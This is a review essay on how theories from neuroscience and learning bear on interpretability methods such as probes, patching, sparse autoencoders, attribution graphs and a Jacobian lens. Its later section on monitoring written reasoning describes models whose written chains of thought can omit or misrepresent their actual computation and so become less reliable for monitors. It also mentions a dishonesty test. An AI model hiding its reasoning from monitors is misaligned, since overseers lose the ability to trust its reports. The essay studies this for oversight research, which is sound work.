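They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", followed by the name of a plant. The model separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, but learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, only between the 40th and 200th. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a transformer trained on an artificial grammar. That model learned the most general word categories by step 24,000 of 150,000 and narrower ones gradually afterwards.

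These results show that the order can hold in a transformer, but both studies used artificial sentences with a neat hierarchy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory also assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, whereas GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. They list the role of the transformer architecture as an open problem. They examined GPT-2's vectors only after training, because the table for its training text would have taken a lot of computation to build and decompose, so they did not predict the order in which GPT-2 learned anything.

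Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that the earlier theory does not apply to word vectors learned from raw text, because it takes the labelled properties as given and does not model the text itself. They instead start from the observation that words close together in a taxonomy tend to appear near each other in text. "Tree", for example, occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". They derive from this that the main directions of the word vectors should first separate broad branches, such as animals and plants, and then finer ones. They found this arrangement in word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, and in the final matrix of Google's Gemma 2B.

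This is evidence about where concepts end up, not when the model learns them, but it is still useful for interpretability. Nava and Wyart show that word counts alone can produce a geometry in which a "bird" direction branches off an "animal" direction. A researcher who finds this geometry therefore can't conclude from it that the model has a special mechanism for taxonomies, and would need an intervention to show that the model uses it as a taxonomy.

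### How models acquire facts

A theory of regularities can explain broad categories more easily than facts such as a person's birthplace, which nothing else in the data implies. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained transformers with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. They tested the models on people they had seen in training but with new wordings, so that the models could not succeed just by repeating memorised sentences.

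Learning had three phases. The models quickly learned how common each answer was overall, such as which cities were frequent birthplaces. Their performance then stalled at the level of a model that knew nothing about any individual. They learned who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

The general statistics came first, as the theory of Saxe and colleagues would suggest, but the plateau had a cause that is absent in linear networks. During the plateau, the models were learning to attend to the person's name when predicting a fact about that person. Until they did, the error signal mostly reached irrelevant words. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with its attention weights fixed to those of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau, so the need to learn where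 to attend explains why the original models could not learn the facts sooner.

In the study, the models also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never seen as soon as they knew facts about real members of the population. They were less confident on average about unseen people than about familiar ones, but this kind of hallucination seems to arise along with factual knowledge rather than later as a separate fault.

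*LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining on ordinary text in intervals of 20,000 steps. The models forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval, while they learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. A user therefore cannot tell from frequency alone whether a model knows a fact.

The way knowledge is tested also matters. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, in the same order across several model families. A theory that assigns each fact a single learning time would miss this difference.

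*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) works out equations for how a one-layer model with linear attention learns. The equations help explain why a model trained on varied wordings of a fact can use that fact in new wordings, and the paper reports the same effect in modern models. Like the work on categories, this explains a general pattern but not why a large model has learned one fact and not another.

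### Fast and slow memory

Adding facts after training can also make a model forget old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model on facts about new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention showed the same collapse, so the damage was probably in the MLP layers, where new associations overwrote old ones.

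The theory of complementary learning systems suggests why brains might avoid losing old knowledge when they learn something new. In this theory, the hippocampus learns individual episodes quickly, while the neocortex slowly learns what many episodes have in common. The hippocampus can replay recent episodes among older ones, so the neocortex takes in new information gradually without losing what it learned before.

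A language model's context resembles the hippocampus, and its weights the cortex, in how quickly they take in new information. A model can use a new fact in its prompt at once, while training on it takes many steps and can damage other knowledge. Context and weights also generalise differently. According to research cited in *The Future of Facts*, a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", and models handle such reversals much better when the fact is in the prompt.

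But the theory is mainly about how the two systems work together, and a standard language model has no equivalent of that interaction. Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If a user says that Anna has moved to Lille and then starts a new conversation, the model has no trace of it. An application can save a note and insert it into later prompts, but the note is still only part of the context. A developer can also train the model on old conversations, but the model doesn't do this itself as it reads. The theory therefore can't explain how a fact gets from a prompt into the weights of a standard model, because no such process takes place.

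The theory explains interference better. Mixing the original biographies into the new training data, in line with the theory, helped Zucchet and colleagues' models recover much of the lost knowledge but did not prevent the initial collapse. This replay was only a partial remedy, even though the researchers had the original data and could choose how much to include.

#### The debate over schemas

Old knowledge also affects how people learn new things. In experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, European readers of an Indigenous North American story later recalled the characters "fishing", when in the story they were hunting seals. Psychologists explain such errors with schemas, which are general frameworks of knowledge that people use to interpret events. A schema for restaurants, for example, includes ordering, eating and paying.

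Many researchers treat schemas as a separate kind of memory, distinct from both episodes and ordinary facts. Brain recordings offer some support for this view, since information that fits a schema tends to engage the prefrontal cortex, while information that clashes with one engages the hippocampus more strongly. In *The Schema Spectrum*, Samiei, Precup and Richards argue instead that memories range from detailed to abstract, and that "schema" is a label for the abstract end. On their view, the two brain regions differ in how abstract their representations are.

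Samiei and colleagues draw part of their argument from language models, which seem to behave as if they had schemas although nobody built schemas into them. A model can use new information in the prompt at once if it fits what the model has already learned. Information that partly fits may come out distorted towards that earlier learning, and information that does not fit needs further training, which can overwrite older knowledge. The researchers match these three cases to processes in people called integration, assimilation and accommodation.

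The comparison supports their point that schema-like behaviour doesn't require a special store. It is weaker as an explanation of language models. In people, integration leaves a lasting memory, while a model that uses a fact from its prompt doesn't retain it afterwards. Conflicting information can also succeed without training, since the models that Yu and colleagues tested sometimes answered with a false capital given in the prompt. The three categories are also easy to apply after seeing the result. To make a prediction, one would have to measure beforehand how well a new fact fits, perhaps by the probability the model assigns to it, and check whether the model distorts the facts with a middling fit.

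### Finding the training text behind an output

A user who wants to know why a model gave an answer may simply want to see the text it learned the answer from. Theories of learning describe kinds of information and when a model picks them up, but they don't name documents. Training-data attribution tries to do that. In principle, one could remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. This is far too expensive to do for each document in a large training set, so researchers estimate the effect instead. The classical estimate is the influence function:

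influence = −(gradient of the output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the document's loss).

The gradients describe how small changes in the weights affect the output and the model's error on the document, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. A document has a large influence if the same weight changes strongly affect both the model's error on it and the output.

The formula treats a document's influence as fixed. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the network of Saxe and colleagues to show that influence changes during training. Examples about dogs help the network learn about sparrows while it is learning to separate animals from plants, but hinder it once it moves on to separating mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog examples confirmed this reversal. Briefly removing an example was most harmful when its estimated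 influence peaked.

They then measured influence between classes of tokens in Pythia language models. Repeated patterns of the kind induction heads pick up began to affect one another as early as step 128, and this influence peaked around step 30,000. Learning about opening brackets at first helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, but soon hindered it. In a separate small model, extra training on repeated patterns sped up the formation of induction heads much more when it came as the heads were starting to form than when it came earlier.

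This is the best example so far of a theory of learning improving an interpretability method. A method that adds up a document's influence over all of training could give a total near zero for a document that helped at one stage and hurt at another. The total might still be correct for the finished model, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but it would not show how the document shaped the model during training. However, their language-model results are averages over classes of tokens, so a user could not use them to find a particular document.

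Methods that do look for particular texts draw little on theories of learning. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model to make the text it generated more likely, and separately to make it less likely, then look for the training samples on which the model's loss changes most. They report better results than earlier methods on models with known training data, but still describe finding the most influential data as "a fundamental open problem".

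In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) made the problem easier to score by training nine models further on invented encyclopedia articles. The task was to find the article that supported each answer among decoys on the same topic that lacked the crucial fact. The best existing search method placed the right article in its top ten 37.3% of the time on average, and their own method did so 52.2% of the time. Even with a known and limited set of candidates, their method left the right article out of its top ten in nearly half of cases. The article that supports an answer may also not be the one that caused it, since the model could have learned the same fact elsewhere.

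*DebugLM* (2026) trains a model with source tags so that it can later identify which dataset, though not which document, an answer came from. For comparison, the paper applied a keyword search to the answers of a Llama-3-8B model trained without tags. The search identified the right dataset 58% of the time on average, but its success ranged from 96% on two datasets to zero on another. A keyword search can find a source through shared vocabulary without revealing anything about how the model learned from it.

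Many of a model's answers cannot be traced to a single training text. Thousands of pages say that Paris is the capital of France, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Attribution is more informative for rare facts, but the most obvious source may still be only part of the explanation. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, a model could learn an obscure person's birthplace only after earlier biographies had taught it to attend to names. Those biographies helped produce the answer, but a search for the fact would miss them because they never mentioned the person.

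## What current interpretability methods could and could not gain

Most interpretability methods work on a trained model without examining its training data. Researchers record the model's activations, change them, break them into simpler parts, or read what the model writes before it answers. Several of these methods resemble methods in neuroscience, so researchers have already borrowed a good deal from that field. A theory of memory or learning would improve a method only if researchers learned something new from it, such as where to look, what to change or which result would prove them wrong.

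### Probes and representational similarity

A linear probe takes in a model's activations on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and returns a rule for telling the labels apart. The usual rule is

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the activation vector and training sets w and b. In a brain-imaging counterpart from 2001, James Haxby and co-workers showed people pictures of faces, houses, cats and other objects, and worked out the category from the pattern of activity across part of the visual cortex. They could often do so even after leaving out the places that responded most strongly to that category.

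A linear probe's high accuracy can be misleading. GPT-2 small has 768 activations per token, enough for a probe to separate almost any 769 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore have to test a probe on new examples.

A probe that passes this test may still have found information that the model doesn't use. Suppose one activation is 1 for sentences in the past tense and 0 for others, but every later layer multiplies it by zero. A probe could decode the tense perfectly from that activation, but changing it would not affect the output. Similarly, a pattern that an experimenter can decode from a brain scan may not influence anything else in the brain. Gong's probe on the N-back task is a milder case of this problem, because it far outperformed the models' own answers.

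Representational similarity analysis converts the activations for a set of items into a table of how similar each pair is. Suppose the similarities in a model are 0.8 for dog and cat, 0.3 for cat and car, and 0.2 for dog and car, while those in a brain region are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The pairs rank in the same order, so the model and the brain region organise these items alike. Researchers can make this comparison without matching individual neurons between the two. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and co-workers introduced the method in 2008 and used it to compare recordings from monkeys with scans of people who saw the same 92 pictures. It can also be used to compare two language models, or two layers of one model.

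A match between tables does not show that two systems work the same way. Nava and Wyart derived a taxonomy-like arrangement of concepts from word counts alone, so two systems could share that arrangement only because they learned from similar text.

A theory could help researchers choose what to measure with either method. Researchers usually probe for everyday concepts, such as truth or sentiment. The theory of associative memory suggests measuring something less obvious, the gap in match strength between the best-matching key and the next best, and implies that retrieval errors should become more common as this gap shrinks. The learning theory of Saxe and colleagues implies that, partway through training, a probe that distinguishes animals from plants should succeed while one that distinguishes birds from fish still fails.

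Neither theory can show that the model uses the information a probe reads, because that requires an intervention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies circuit tracing to linear probes. This method can identify the earlier features that contribute to a probe's score, which helps explain where the information came from, but not what later layers do with it.

### Ablation and activation patching

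Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do, much as neuroscientists study patients or animals with brain lesions. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations, is closer to stimulating a brain area with an electrode. Activation patching has no exact counterpart, since nobody can copy the state of a brain region from one moment and insert it at another.

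Patching takes in two prompts, a component and a measure of the output. Suppose the measure is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Warsaw". It is 4 on the France prompt and −4 on the Poland prompt, and it rises to 2 when the model processes the Poland prompt with one head's activation from the France prompt. That head accounts for

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75,

or three quarters of the difference.

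Neuroscientists learned not to infer what a brain area does from a single lesion, because damage anywhere may impair the harder of two tasks more. They look for a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs task A but not task B, and another kind does the reverse. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and co-workers found that people with amnesia could gradually learn to predict the weather from a set of cards but remembered little about the training session. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the session but had trouble learning the predictions. Task difficulty alone can't explain both results. Interpretability researchers could apply the same standard when they claim that an attention head performs one function and not another.

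A prior hypothesis also narrows the search. Attention heads can compensate for one another, so researchers may have to disable them in pairs. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and a model with 5,000 heads has about 12.5 million. Large searches also produce false positives. If none of the 144 heads mattered and each had a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, about seven would pass.

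The key-value account of attention suggests a more specific experiment than replacing a head's whole output. Replacing only the keys should change which tokens the head attends to, and replacing only the values should change the information it retrieves from them. Dinh and colleagues ran a version of this experiment. Jonas and Kording's lesions to a microprocessor show how little researchers may learn without such a hypothesis.

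Even a good hypothesis can't prevent other heads from compensating, and it may lead researchers to overlook components outside it. It may also hold for some wordings of a task but not others. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) revisited the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. The paper traced a separate circuit for every prompt that each of three language models answered correctly, and found no single circuit for the task. The circuits changed systematically with the prompt's structure and fell into a few groups. A patching result averaged over many prompts may therefore describe a mixture of mechanisms that no individual prompt uses.

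### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder descends from a model of the visual cortex. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex tend to respond to edges at a particular place and angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that they do so because the brain describes each image with only a few active neurons. Their program learned a set of patterns φ from patches of natural photographs by minimising

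Σ (image − Σ_i a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ_i S(a_i),

where a_i is how strongly pattern i contributes to the image and S is a penalty on activity. The patterns it learned were small, oriented edges, much like those that the neurons respond to.

A sparse autoencoder takes in a language model's activations x and returns a short list of active features z, whose weighted sum x̂ approximates x. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss as the average of

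‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths. With λ = 0.1, a description with an error of 0.5 and two features of strengths 2 and 1 has a loss of 0.8. A more accurate description, with an error of 0.3 but six features of strength 1, has a loss of 0.9, so training prefers the shorter one.

Olshausen and Field's model finds the strength of each pattern in an image over many steps, during which similar patterns compete to explain the same part of the image. A typical sparse autoencoder finds its feature strengths in a single step, which takes much less computation but gives overlapping features less opportunity to compete.

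#### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active at a time. They then gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

When all features were equally common, three of the four methods reproduced about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, which strictly limits the number of active features for every input, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four methods reproduced 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

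The theory of associative memory helps explain why this task is hard. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in size. If 20 features of strength 1 are active, their overlaps give every inactive feature a spurious score, typically about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 in size. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then score at least 1, as high as a typical active one. The same crosstalk limits Hopfield's network. It doesn't always prevent recovery, since TopK found nearly all the features in the easier setting. The theory lets researchers estimate in advance which features a simple readout is likely to confuse.

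#### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features each on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. The first kept its output directions (the decoder) fixed at random values. The second did the same with its input directions (the encoder), which determine when each feature becomes active. The third, called "soft-frozen", could adjust its output directions but had to keep each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

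The soft-frozen autoencoders scored close to the ordinary ones on all four standard measures: 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone.

These results show that good scores on the four measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's real features. The results are less damaging to sparse autoencoders themselves, because the soft-frozen version could still learn a lot. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point and 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that point. Among 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09.

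The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. With a fixed decoder, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and fact editing to between 0.57 and 0.62. At one sparsity setting, however, the concept-detection score matched the ordinary autoencoder's 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the approach.

Theory could still improve autoencoders by suggesting better forms of competition between features, and a theory of learning could suggest which rare features they have probably missed. But theory can't supply a list of true features to check the results against. Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with neurons that other scientists had recorded independently, but no equivalent record exists for a language model.

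### Attribution graphs

Sparse features are more useful for explaining an output if researchers know how they affect one another. The method in *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLP layers with transcoders and produces a graph of the steps between a single prompt and the output. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations.

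Each node in the graph is an input token, an active feature or a possible output. The weight of the edge between two features is roughly

activity of the source × effect of one unit of the source on the target.

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and each unit of activity adds 0.4 to the input of an "Austin" feature, the edge between them has a weight of 1.2. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), for example, keeps the features that account for 80% of the contribution to the output and the edges that account for 95% of the total effect.

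The method's sparse features derive indirectly from models of the visual cortex, and its graphs resemble a wiring diagram that shows only the connections in use on one occasion. Its developers estimated that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from that quarter.

#### Why attention looks where it does

To calculate the edges, researchers hold the attention weights fixed at the values they had on the prompt. In the example of Anna, Anne and Boris, the graph could show that "Lyon" reached the output from Anna's entry, but not why the head attended to that entry instead of Anne's, which is the main thing to explain about a retrieval. The method's developers acknowledge that this omission makes the graph useless for many prompts. Researchers were still fixing attention in 2026, for example in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language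 Models* and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*.

One remedy is to break down the attention score itself. If both positions consist of features, the dot product of the query and the key splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_i · M g_j).

Here a_i and f_i are the strengths and directions of the features at the query position, b_j and g_j are those at the earlier position, and M combines the head's query and key matrices.

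Suppose the pair "question about Anna" and "entry for this name" contributes 3 to the score of Anna's entry, 1.5 to Anne's and 0 to Boris's. The pair "question about a town" and "entry contains a town" contributes 2 to each of the three scores. The totals are 5, 3.5 and 2, which give attention weights of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The second pair supplies 40% of the score for Anna's entry but has no effect on these weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

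A theory of retrieval could help most here. It would focus researchers on how far a score exceeds competing scores, rather than on its size, and they could use it to predict the effect of adding a competing entry. If someone added an entry for Annie with a score of 4.5, the weight on Anna's entry would fall to about 0.53, and errors should become more likely. Anyone who knows the attention formula can do this arithmetic, so the theory deserves credit only if researchers can also use it to predict Annie's score before measuring it.

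Several groups have begun to address this gap. The method's original developers have added a way to split attention scores into pairs of features. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses an attribution method that accounts for competition within the softmax. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* further trains a finished model to make its attention sparse, which leaves fewer links to explain. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive Anthropic tool for examining attention heads. These advances mostly come from the mathematics of transformers. Even a complete account of attention would miss errors like those Gong found, where content from other items corrupts the answer through a route other than attention.

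### A theory of the brain applied to Claude

The most prominent recent use of a brain theory in interpretability involves global workspace theory, a theory of conscious access. It holds that specialised parts of the brain do most of their work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to the other parts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

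They started with representations that the model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ).

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

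#### What the interventions changed

In the main intervention, the team measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions an activation contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

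Another experiment shows directly that a model may not use information that researchers can read from it. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal representations while it read the question. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when continuing the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, though the team tested only eight passages.

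In a related test, the team built probes for the unstated steps without using the J-lens, then split each probe into a part that the lens vectors could express and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the team stopped the change from spreading to the lens part.

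The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. This fits the theory's distinction between flexible reasoning and automatic processing.

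#### Whether the theory predicted the results

Before they ran most of the experiments, the researchers had a list of properties from the theory to test. They selected representations only by whether the model could report them, then checked whether these could also be deliberately controlled, took part in reasoning, served many tasks, and played little part in automatic ones. Any of these tests could have failed. However, the paper reports no numerical forecasts set in advance.

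Better evidence comes from tests that outside experts proposed. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. After reading a draft of the paper, they objected that it had not demonstrated ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues later blended the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In early layers the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the model they switched sharply to one country or the other.

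The two neuroscientists also suggested a test in which a person has to avoid the obvious response. The researchers gave the model a passage that implied France without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often.

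The theory also led to a new training method. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should also change its uninterrupted behaviour. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to give honest, principled reflections when asked to pause. Its dishonesty score then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test that had it summarise work containing an invented software bug, even though the test never asked it to reflect. Removing the lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

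Still, the results don't clearly favour workspace theory over simpler explanations. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In the same set of commentaries, he argues that a model that performs several steps in one pass must store the intermediate results somewhere, and that a consistent format would let many circuits use them. That is reason to expect many of the swap results without any theory of consciousness. Nanda thinks the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions but warns that "it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis". The sharp switch between countries also has other possible explanations, since earlier work had found sharp boundaries between representations in middle layers.

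Some of the theory also fits poorly. A brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, which a standard transformer lacks. The J-lens typically finds about 25 active vectors at each position and layer, while human working memory is commonly estimated to hold three or four items. But some of those vectors overlap in meaning, and later analyses suggest that a layer usually holds only one or two distinct ideas, with about six across all the layers. The most serious problem is that Gurnee and colleagues cannot say in advance whether an arbitrary task will use the workspace. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't use it, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the workspace true by definition.

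### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A monitor, either a person or another model, can read this text for mistakes, deception or plans that the final answer leaves out. Such monitoring is the only method discussed here that doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the developer must make the reasoning visible. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this monitoring had become less reliable for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

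Psychologists have long had reasons to distrust people's accounts of their own thinking. In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson and co-workers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Dehaene and Naccache see a parallel in earlier research on Claude, where its description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually did so.

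The parallel shows that fluent explanations can be wrong without any intention to deceive. It can't explain why monitoring became less reliable for one model, or estimate how often that model's reasoning is misleading. The drop in reliability is more likely due to how the developer trained the model and how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down.

Experiments on Claude support the second possibility in a limited way. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps, and the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. If a model can calculate without writing, the steps it does write may merely accompany a calculation that happens elsewhere. But removing the workspace vectors hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, so it apparently relied partly on the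 written steps.

The most direct way to check whether a model uses its written reasoning is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes that 4 + 17 = 21, and a researcher changes 21 to 22 before letting it continue. If the final answer changes from 49 to 51, the model used the written number. If it stays at 49, the model either corrected for the error or reached the answer another way. This test follows the same logic as activation patching and doesn't require a theory of the brain.

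Workspace theory suggests also comparing the written reasoning with what the J-lens shows. After Claude received fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud" even when the output didn't mention the problem. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic and bypass the workspace, and that the lens may miss concepts without a single-token name. The comparison can therefore reveal some omissions, but finding none doesn't show that the written reasoning is complete.

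### Limits that no theory of memory removes

All these methods except reading the reasoning need a model's activations, and most also need its weights. The developers of many leading models keep both private. Anthropic could study Claude this way because it owns Claude, while Nanda had to use an open model to replicate the results. Outsiders might use a theory to predict a model's errors from prompts and answers alone, but they couldn't check whether the theory's proposed mechanism caused those errors.

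Current methods can also produce more features than people can examine. Training an autoencoder with 73,728 features on each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers would produce about 1.9 million features. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 16 years of full-time work, and Gemma-2-2B is small by current standards. Automated descriptions help, but Korznikov and colleagues' tests show that such descriptions can easily make near-random features look meaningful. Researchers could use a theory to choose which features to examine first, but they might miss anything the theory doesn't cover.

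The hardest limit may be how few prompts these methods can explain. Each attribution graph covers a single prompt, and the method's developers got satisfying graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A theory of retrieval might raise that share by helping with prompts where the difficulty lies in attention, but nobody has measured by how much. It wouldn't help where the transcoders imitate the model badly, or where the answer depends on too many small contributions to summarize briefly.

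| Method | What goes in and comes out | Already taken from neuroscience | What a theory could add | What it could not do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probes | Activations and labels in; a rule for reading a concept out | Decoding of brain scans | Less obvious quantities to probe, such as a key's lead over its rivals | Show that the model uses the information |
| Representational similarity analysis | Activations for a set of items in; a table of similarities out | The whole method | Forecasts of which distinctions appear first in training | Show that two systems use the same mechanism |
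| Ablation and activation patching | Prompts and a chosen component in; a change in output out | Lesion and stimulation studies, double dissociation | A smaller search, and separate predictions for keys and values | Stop other components from compensating |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations in; a short list of active features out | Sparse coding in the visual cortex | Estimates of crosstalk, and better competition between features | Supply a list of the model's true features |
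| Attribution graphs | One prompt in; a graph of contributing features out | Sparse coding, indirectly | An account of why attention favours one item over its rivals | Explain errors that arise outside attention |
| Jacobian lens | Activations in; words the model is disposed to say out | Tests from global workspace theory | More tests with forecasts fixed in advance | Reveal automatic processing that bypasses the workspace |
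| Written reasoning | The model's text in; a judgement about its reasons out | Warnings from research on human self-explanation | Comparisons between the text and internal activity | Make the text a faithful record |
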